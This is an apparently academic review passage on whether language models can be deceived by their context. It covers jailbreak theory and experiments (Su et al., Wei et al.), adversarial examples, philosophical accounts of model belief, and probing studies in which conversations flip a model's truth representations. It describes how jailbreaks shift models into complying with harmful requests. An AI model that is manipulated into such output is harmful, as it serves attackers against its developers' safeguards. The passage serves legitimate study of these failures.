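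$$\text{average gap on harmful prompts} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,(\text{average gap on training data} + \text{sampling error}).$$

Suppose 2 percent of the prompts are harmful and the bracket equals 0.004. The gap on harmful prompts is then at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that predicts its training data well will therefore also reproduce the harmful part, unless that part is very small.

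They next assume that safety training makes harmful passages less probable without eliminating them, citing experiments in which safety-trained models produced such passages in response to direct requests. They then choose a small threshold $p$ and define the "harmful zone" as the set of output distributions that give harmful passages a total probability of at least $p$. If $p$ is 0.01, an attacker at the edge of the zone would need a hundred attempts on average to get one harmful passage. A query jailbreaks the model if it puts the output distribution in this zone.

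Their last assumption is that the attacker can find queries that move the distribution a distance of up to $\epsilon$ towards the harmful zone. They then prove that the attacker can jailbreak the model with a probability of at least

$$1 - \gamma_s \,(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)) .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's power and with the ratio of harmful to safe passages. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly safety training has concentrated models in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach. If $a_\epsilon$ is 1, then $\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is about 0.84, and with a $\gamma_s$ of 1 the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 84 percent. With a $\gamma_s$ of 5, this lower bound falls to 21 percent, and with a $\gamma_s$ of 7 it is negative and guarantees nothing. The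 probability concerns which model training produces, not how many of an attacker's attempts succeed.

Su and colleagues label this theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is stronger than what they prove. The result depends heavily on the assumption about $\epsilon$. The theorem doesn't establish whether an attacker who can only reword a request can move a particular model's distribution far enough, which is an empirical question. The guarantee would also fail if safety training were concentrated enough, though Su and colleagues think this is unrealistic because there are so many ways to write a harmful passage. They acknowledge that their framework may not fully cover multi-turn conversations, and that what counts as harmful depends on culture and law.

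Under this definition, a query is a jailbreak if the resulting distribution is in the harmful zone, whether the query contains a lie, an honest statement of purpose, a story or a string like Carol's. The definition doesn't refer to truth or belief. It gives "the distribution shifted" an exact meaning, but showing that a statistical description excludes a mental one would take a further argument.

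### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A year earlier, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the training in prediction or instruction-following. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

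In mismatched generalisation, the inputs are out of distribution only relative to the safety training. They may be well within the pre-training distribution, which is why the model can understand them. Competing objectives do not require unusual inputs.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests. When they sent the requests unchanged, GPT-4 complied with 3 percent of them and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one method worked on each of the two. When they reversed the instructions in one attack based on competing objectives, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25 percent to zero, so the effect depended on what the instructions meant. In an attack based on mismatched generalisation, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand the request, but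 GPT-4 could and sometimes complied. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem by itself. They couldn't examine the internals of these models, all of which are now obsolete, and they described their confirmation as indirect.

Later researchers have kept both explanations and added to them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a prominent hypothesis, calls the reasons for failure "insufficiently understood", and tries to refine them by asking which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

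Su and colleagues trace part of the trouble to a particular term in the training objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically maximise

$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same divergence as in the nurse example and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The second term stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier version, for instance into refusing everything. Wei and colleagues had already cited this term as a reason why safety and pre-training compete. Su and colleagues add that it preserves harmful passages in the output distribution, because the earlier version gave them some probability. In their modified training, when a prompt is harmful, the new model has to stay close to the old model's response to a safer version of that prompt. The average success rate of attacks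 fell from 42 to 37 percent on one benchmark and from 28 to 21 percent on another, with only a slight loss of helpfulness.

Neither of the two explanations mentions falsehood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* counts a claim that a request is for research or education as an example of competing objectives, but a false claim of this kind might work in another way. In the nurse example, the chatbot follows the same policy with Bob as with everybody else, and his sentence works by changing the chatbot's estimate of who he is. The objectives needn't compete any more than they did before he typed it, and the input isn't unusual.

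### Were the image classifiers fooled?

People were describing machine-learning systems as "fooled" long before there were chatbots. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images that people can't recognise but that image classifiers label with 99.99 percent confidence, such as white-noise static labelled as a lion. They called these "fooling images" and wrote that the networks "believe" them to be familiar objects. Other researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. Images designed to cause such errors are called adversarial examples.

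Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the classifiers are responding to real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image, scaled so that its average is zero. With a label $y$ of $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, the feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0,$$

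which means that it tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. It is robust if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst small change to each image. Something like the shape of the ears might be robust, while a faint texture might be useful but easy to reverse.

To show that such non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images imperceptibly so that a classifier put each one in a different class, and then relabelled the images to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, the new classifiers were right 63.3 percent of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all the images in each class the same wrong label,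 so that everything visible to a person pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained information about real cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image ought not to matter.

Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for the claim in its title. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features.

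A classifier that relies on a pattern might be making a mistake even if the pattern predicts the label. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, distinguishes artifacts from both signal and noise. Artifacts are useful for prediction but are products of the way we process the data. For example, sunlight flickering through the trees of a German forest used to give Buckner a visual migraine whenever he cycled there. The jagged shape in his vision predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. Whether something is an artifact can also depend on our purposes. A lens flare is usually a flaw in a photograph, but the director of a *Star Trek* film deliberately included hundreds.

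Buckner adds that for most adversarial examples there is no fact about what the image "really" shows, because somebody generated it artificially. Without such a fact, it is hard to say what the classifier got wrong, and so hard to say that anyone fooled it. The claim that there is no such fact is more convincing for static than for the altered photograph, which began as a picture of a real panda.

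Jailbreaks differ from these cases because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the attacker is trying to elicit something the model can do rather than cause an error. The resulting answers often seemed accurate to the researchers. If the chatbot answers Bob's question about drug doses, every word of the answer may be true. Its mistake, if it made one, was about whether Bob is a nurse. If it answers Carol because of her string, it has broken its developers' rule, but it may not have got anything wrong about her.

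## Can a next-token predictor have beliefs for a context to make false?

On the traditional definition, Bob could deceive the chatbot about being a nurse only if the chatbot can have beliefs. Many people think it obviously can't, because a language model only predicts the next token. If they are right, no context can give a model a false belief, and anyone who says a user tricked it is speaking figuratively.

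### "All it does is sequence prediction"

In 2022, Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If you ask which country is south of Rwanda, a friend and a question-answering program built on a language model might both answer "Burundi". Shanahan allows that the model might in some sense know which words usually follow the question, but denies that this amounts to knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though that completion doesn't state a fact.

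Shanahan argues that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. A friend who tells us a fact about Burundi can look at a map, ask somebody else, and change his mind. A bare model has no access to anything it could check its words against. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but we would be speaking figuratively if we said the encyclopedia knew it.

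This argument depends on what the predictor is connected to, so it leaves room for exceptions. In a later note, Shanahan ranks systems by how natural it is to speak of their beliefs. The bare model, which is entirely passive, ranks lowest. A simple chatbot is less passive, but it can't walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, the kind of situation where Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs. The ranking then rises from models that accept images to models that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally to models that control a robot or an avatar. Speaking of beliefs requires fewer caveats at each step. Many commercial assistants can now search the web and run code, so they rank well above a simple chatbot.

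Shanahan still urges caution about the higher levels. An image model that outputs "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to a kennel in the image. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model rates how useful an action would be, such as finding a sponge. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to rate whether it is possible. The robot acts in the physical world, but its language model learned from text alone, and the robot uses language for very little.

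If Shanahan is right, the abilities that make it more plausible that a model has beliefs also create more opportunities to deceive it. An assistant with web access can check a railway timetable against another website and correct a mistake, but it can also come across a forged timetable.

Shanahan's statement that models "do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for saying that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. Shanahan rejects some readers' conclusion from the 2022 paper that next-token predictors can't have beliefs at all.

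### Hammers and strings

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the name "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it "only" predicts the next token. The fallacy is to conclude that a system can't have a cognitive capacity because we can also describe the system in simpler, non-mental terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of neurons that fire. To make the argument valid, a critic would have to show that a system that predicts tokens can't implement the capacity.

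What training rewards is different from how the model earns the reward. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare training with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true. People still track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. Similarly, a model might predict the next word of a physics textbook more accurately if it represented some physics.

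These replies remove an objection, but they don't give us a reason to think that models have beliefs. A sundial can show that it is noon without believing it. Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that a language model resembles "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Blockhead's programmers have stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask. It can converse like an adult, but only by looking up these answers, and most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent.

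Blockhead and a person could produce the same conversation, so we would have to examine how each produced it. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads. But they also say that we often can't tell what a model is capable of from its architecture, size and training objective, and that we need experiments on trained models. Even a model with some cognitive capacities might not have beliefs, if belief also requires something else, such as desires.

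### The intentional stance

People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating the thing "as if it were a rational agent". We ask what goal the behaviour would serve and what would have to be true for it to achieve that goal, then use the answers to predict what the thing will do next.

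Suppose a model has read the forged timetable, in which the last train leaves at 23:40 instead of 22:10, and is planning a traveller's evening. If we take the intentional stance, we say that the model wants to get her home and believes she has until 23:40. We can then predict that it will leave time for dessert at ten o'clock and won't suggest a hotel. Somebody who knew all the model's weights could make the same predictions without mentioning beliefs, but would need billions of calculations for every word.

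Shanahan regards this way of talking as a convenient shorthand, which is harmless with a watch because nobody expects a watch to respond to correction. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough, whatever is going on inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, count Dennett among the interpretationists.

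Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief, along with your others, were true. One output can therefore fit several combinations of belief and desire. When a model completes the girl's sentence in the novel with "Melbourne", it may believe that Melbourne is the capital and want to tell the truth, or it may believe that Canberra is the capital and want to continue the story. We can only choose between these interpretations by looking at what else the model does.

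### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. With people, we can use money. Suppose you announce a probability $x$ that a statement is true, and I pay you $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it is false. If your real degree of belief is $p$, you expect to receive

$$p\,\big(1-(1-x)^2\big) + (1-p)\,(1-x^2),$$

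which is highest when $x = p$. If you are 70 percent sure, you expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. This payment rule is called the Brier score. It doesn't work on a model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

Researchers can inspect and alter a model's activations far more easily than they can a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four standards for calling such a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

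Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know, such as the capital of France. If a model's beliefs are to explain its success, many of them should be true. Researchers can't measure accuracy on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether humans have free will. Even on settled questions, a probe might score well by detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as whether most Westerners believe the statement.

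A coherent representation treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either as false. We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's probabilities for the two should add up to one. Some early probes for truth failed on sentences as simple as "Paris is not the capital of France". But coherence isn't sufficient either, because a representation of what is true in a consistent novel would also be coherent.

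Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Otherwise, researchers couldn't trust the method on questions whose answers they don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model might track the truth about each subject in a different way, and they cite weak evidence that models do.

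The last standard, use, requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose it is raining, and a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher finds the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes them in the direction that seems to represent falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation.

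Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones. A reasonable believer with bad evidence can be badly wrong, and they note that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could in principle "trick it into having terrible beliefs". They compare this to Descartes's demon, which deceives a person about everything. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test, and they hope to extend the method to false beliefs once it works for true ones. To show that the forged timetable deceived a model, a researcher might therefore check a probe on undisputed facts before using it on the departure time.

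They say less about how a model's beliefs should change. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns $E$ should replace each earlier probability with a conditional one:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E).$$

A model's beliefs might change during a conversation as it takes in new information. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether these changes must follow any rule. Without a rule, it is hard to tell a model that has learned something false from one that has started writing a different kind of text.

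### Representations without stable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but much less sure that models act on beliefs and desires.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. The researchers could still use probes on the model's activations to determine whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Altering such activations can change the moves that the model predicts, which is evidence that it uses them. The model also hadn't simply memorised games. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the model played those games just as well as the others.

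Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. One of these theories holds that a state represents whatever it was selected to respond to. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states were selected because they helped toads catch flies. Training similarly favours weights that reduce a model's prediction errors. This kind of theory explains how a state can be wrong, as when a toad snaps at a bead, and a system can be deceived only if its states can be wrong.

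A language model's actions may be limited to producing text, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. One version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder, while a later version's offers didn't change. They think such behaviour suggests planning but isn't decisive evidence of it.

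Their greatest worry is that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They consider two replies. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs, and the model doesn't always believe what it says.

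These replies have opposite implications for the forged timetable. If each session has its own agent, the agent that reads the forgery may believe that the last train leaves at 23:40. It may never have believed anything else, but it can still be deceived, just as a person can be deceived about a train she has never heard of. If the model is instead trying to please a user who seems to trust the page, it might say "23:40" without believing it. The forger would then have changed the model's answer without deceiving the model.

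### Whose belief would it be?

Suppose a company runs the same weights in two conversations at once, one containing the forged timetable and the other the real one. If the beliefs belong to the trained network, it seems to believe both that the last train leaves at 23:40 and that it leaves at 22:10. If each conversation has its own believer, one is wrong, the other is right, and neither contradicts itself.

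Philosophers distinguish stored beliefs, such as your belief about your date of birth while you are asleep, from beliefs that are currently active. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's stored beliefs would be in its weights and its active beliefs in its activations. A forged page could give the model a false active belief, which would last only as long as the page was in the context. It can't give the model a false stored belief, because it can't change the weights.

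The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be something its holder can revise in response to strong evidence against it. Nothing stored in fixed weights would meet this condition. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that active beliefs might meet it, because models adapt to information in the context. This is a reason to attribute any belief that a context could make false to the conversation rather than to the network.

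But one conversation can contain several points of view. If a user asks for a dialogue between a stationmaster and a passenger who disagree about the last train, the model writes both parts. We could attribute the conflicting beliefs to the two characters, but then the believers are the characters, not the conversation. Philosophers are still working on how to count minds here, if there are any. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is about how to individuate language models, and *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) is about the more basic question of how they might think.

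### Playing a character

According to the role-play account, a model produces the speech of a character cued by its context without thereby holding that character's beliefs. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish the simulator (the model plus the program that samples from it) from the characters it can play. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, though its characters can appear to have them. They describe the model's behaviour as "role-play all the way down", so in their view a jailbreak brings out another character rather than the model's true self.

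They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. The user gives up, the chatbot names an object, and the user then regenerates that reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits all its previous answers, so it can't have settled on one at the start. A model could avoid this by first writing down its choice in text that the user doesn't see. Similarly, the context at any point fits many possible characters, and each new piece of text rules some of them out.

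Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, but a model trained before then may state that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model is playing a helpful character who believes this, as a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have, but the model itself doesn't believe it. If we extend this account to a falsehood in the context, "the forged timetable deceived the model" means that the model is playing a character who believes the forgery.

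So a context might produce a forbidden answer in two ways. It might contain a false claim that misleads the assistant character the model is playing. Or it might make the model play a different character, who would answer even without any false beliefs.

Shanahan and colleagues also propose a test. If the character is saying something false in good faith, the answer's meaning should stay much the same each time the user regenerates it, but if the model is making the answer up, the meaning will vary. Answers based on the forged timetable and on the novel with the 23:40 train should both pass, so the test can't replace the earlier comparison between the two.

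The paper is mainly about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the account fits models after further training, when the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. If nearly every context produces the same assistant, it is harder to say that the assistant is just one character among many.

### Make-believe by the users

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the users do the pretending, rather than the model, as in the role-play account. Widely held theories of language imply that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, because the chatbot doesn't intend to communicate and isn't following social conventions. Mallory accepts this, at least for the chatbots of the time, but holds that the words have a meaning within a game of make-believe. Similarly, when an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines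 a dagger regardless of what the banana farmer intended.

ELIZA, an early chatbot written by Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what people typed and asking simple questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign that the program could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

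We can also use make-believe to talk about the real world. If I tell you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you have to imagine Italy as a boot, but you learn where the town is. In the same way, Mallory argues, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false but still informative. On this view, "the chatbot fell for a forged timetable" would be true only within the make-believe, but the hearer would learn something about what the program actually outputs when given that timetable.

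Mallory doesn't deny that a neural network can contain representations. A parrot's brain may represent the world even if the parrot's words mean nothing. So fictionalism about a chatbot's words is compatible with finding a belief-like state inside the model. If the model has such a state, the forger might literally deceive it, although the model's statement about the train would still have no literal meaning.

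### Who can say that the model was deceived?

The table applies each position to the traditional definition of deception. Most of these philosophers were not writing about misled models, so the right-hand column is largely inference.

| Position | Can a context deceive a model? |
| --- | --- |
| Token prediction rules out belief | No |
| Shanahan | Not a bare model, but it becomes more natural to say so as a system gains ways to find things out |
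| Interpretationism | Yes, if a false belief and a stable goal best explain what the model does |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Yes, to the extent that the model has a belief-like representation and the context makes it wrong |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Perhaps, if models act stably enough to have beliefs |
| Role play | Only in fiction, where the character believes the falsehood |
| Mallory | Only in the users' make-believe, unless the network has beliefs of its own |

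Someone who thinks a next-token predictor can't have beliefs can still accept that the forger functionally deceived the model, because Searcy and Nowicki's definition doesn't require beliefs. Anyone who denies this would have to deny that fireflies deceive one another, or explain why the definition covers insects but not computer programs.

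## What do false statements in the context change inside a model?

Suppose a model learned in training that the last train leaves at 22:10, but a forged timetable in its context lists 23:40, and the model gives a traveller the forged time. Its internal representation of the departure time may have changed to match the forgery, or the model may still represent 22:10 as the true time and merely repeat the timetable. The traveller gets the same answer in both cases, but the model seems to take the falsehood as true only in the first. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell which happened.

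### Wrong examples and late layers

In an early study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models lists of examples with the wrong labels. In their simplest task, a model sorts words into plants, animals and sports. The context might label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the model then has to label "beet". They also used 14 ordinary datasets, including one of financial news sentences. The average accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was 28 percentage points lower with 40 wrong examples than with 40 correct ones. The model was not simply confused, because on tasks with more than two labels it chose the particular wrong label that fitted the pattern about twice as often by the end of the list as at the start.

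To see how the answer developed, they used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to the activations $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here LayerNorm rescales the activations, $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In the early layers of GPT-J, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. On all but two datasets, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, and accuracy with wrong examples then declined. Removing every layer after the 16th raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4 to 47.7 percent and lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.5 points.

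Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to particular attention heads, the attention steps that run in parallel within a layer. Some heads in the late layers attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more probable. When the researchers switched off five of these heads, about 1 percent of the total, the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones shrank by 38.9 percent on average. Switching off five random heads made little difference.

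Halawi and colleagues guessed that the model "knows" the right answer and then imitates the wrong one, in which case it would be repeating a false statement without believing it. But the model may instead have treated the examples as a code in which "sport" means vegetable, which would make "beet: sport" correct. To test this, they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one task. The intermediate layers then did no better than chance, whereas with the original labels they had still favoured the right answer. So the ordinary meaning of the labels does matter. But "positive" might rank first at layer 16 just because it often appears near cheerful sentences, and that would be much less than a belief. The pattern was also much weaker in a larger model, GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2 to 46.1 percent.

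False sentences can affect an answer even when there are no labels to copy. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that models give the correct last word of a statement a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones. The proposed explanation is that false statements tend to occur near each other in the training data, so a model that represents the preceding sentences as false gives a higher probability to another falsehood. When the researchers intervened on the part of the activations that separates true from false, the probability of the correct word tended to rise again. If this explanation is right, the falsehoods changed the output because the model represented them as false, which is almost the opposite of being deceived by them.

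### A factuality probe and opposite day

Both of these experiments used short lists of examples or sentences. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens over several exchanges with a user. The team, which is from Google DeepMind and includes Shanahan, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model Google trained to act as an assistant.

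They collected yes/no questions, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Some were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they had the model read both possible answers and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a probe on 90 percent of the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones and kept the rest for testing. Because the model reads both answers, the probe can score an answer that the model would never give.

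If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin over a set of questions is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

For example, if the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means the probe tends to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

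The first probe failed a simple test. Lampinen and colleagues added a short conversation to the context, in which the user declares that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on the test questions turned negative. The user had openly asked for false answers, so this doesn't seem to show that Gemma now believed that sound travels through a vacuum. The researchers suspected that the probe had found something closer to "the answer that is called for here". In an ordinary context, that is also the factual answer, because training rewards factual answers.

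They therefore fitted a new probe on answers from both the empty context and the opposite-day context, labeling the answers in both by whether they are factually true. This probe must identify the factual answer whether or not the conversation calls for it. If its margin turns negative in another conversation, a simple instruction to answer falsely is a less likely explanation.

The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly in each context.

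| Questions about | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness conversation is a published dialogue in which a different model discusses its own consciousness. In the chakras conversation, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations to Gemma as though Gemma had written the assistant's side.

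### What flips and what doesn't

The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same on general facts through both conversations but turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic. By the end, an answer claiming that the model has conscious experiences scored as more factual than a denial. Some philosophers would dispute the scoring's assumption that the denial is correct, but the chakras questions gave the same result. Gemma's activations changed similarly when it conducted the consciousness conversation itself. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one.

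The reversal was already present about a third of the way through the model, which is where the probe first read factuality reliably. There was no run of layers in which the probe clearly read the old answer before later layers overrode it, so this doesn't look like the late copying that Halawi and colleagues found.

Lampinen and colleagues then had Gemma read an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. From the earlier results alone, Gemma resembles a person persuaded about a single subject, but a person reading both parts of a play aloud wouldn't change her mind at every line.

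Openly fictional stories had much less effect. In one test, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant replied with one about a civilisation that lives inside the sun. The margin on questions about the story barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious, but far less than after the conversations.

The researchers also ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its own earlier replies. The margin on the chakras questions recovered substantially but remained negative. The margin on general facts unexpectedly fell, though Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly.

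### Role play, belief or a misaligned probe

Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit the role-play account. Gemma's representations change to suit the part it is playing, so they swing during the argument and recover when it plays a critic. It also makes little difference whether Gemma wrote the earlier replies. On this reading, the probe measures something like "true according to the current speaker", and what the model learned in training is unaffected.

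Someone who favors the term "belief" could point out that the changes are specific to one subject and survive the opposite-day control. The stories also support this view, because a representation that merely followed the text should also have changed after the story about the sun. The swings in the argument are harder to explain without attributing the beliefs to the two characters, as with the stationmaster and the passenger, which is close to role play.

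Another important difference from the forged timetable is that, in the conversations that had the largest effects, the assistant itself makes the false claims, rather than Gemma reading them in a document that appears reliable. A person who hears a recording of herself saying something may feel pressure to be consistent, even if she has no evidence that it is true.

A third possibility, and a risk that Lampinen and colleagues stress, is that the probe no longer measures factuality at all. This would explain the results of one of their steering experiments. In an empty context, pushing activations in a particular direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no", but after the consciousness conversation, the push worked much as it had in the empty context.

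One way to investigate is to find the direction for truth again in each new context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, did this with four models of between 3 and 12 billion weights. They had each model support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the context. For each condition they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. This gave a truth vector $v_{\text{nc}}$ without the passage and another, $v_{\text{c}}$, with it. The angle between them is

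$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{c}} \cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\|v_{\text{c}}\|\,\|v_{\text{nc}}\|}\right).$$

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers and much more similar in the middle ones, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

A probe that points along the old vector captures a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the new separation between true and false. At 60 degrees it captures half, at 90 degrees none, and beyond that it reverses true and false. So a negative margin could mean that the model now represents a falsehood as true, or that it still separates the two but along a different direction. Adarsh and colleagues found that adding a passage generally increased the separation, although the final-layer results were mixed for models other than Llama. A passage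 that contradicts the model's training therefore doesn't seem to erase the distinction between true and false.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few conversations and concepts. Their probe reads the activations after the model has been given an answer, so they couldn't easily test whether the representation influences which answer it chooses. The study therefore doesn't test use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like representation. Lampinen and colleagues also note that asking the question might change the role the model plays, and that they don't know what mechanism produces the changes in the representations.

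### Changes of mind without a falsehood

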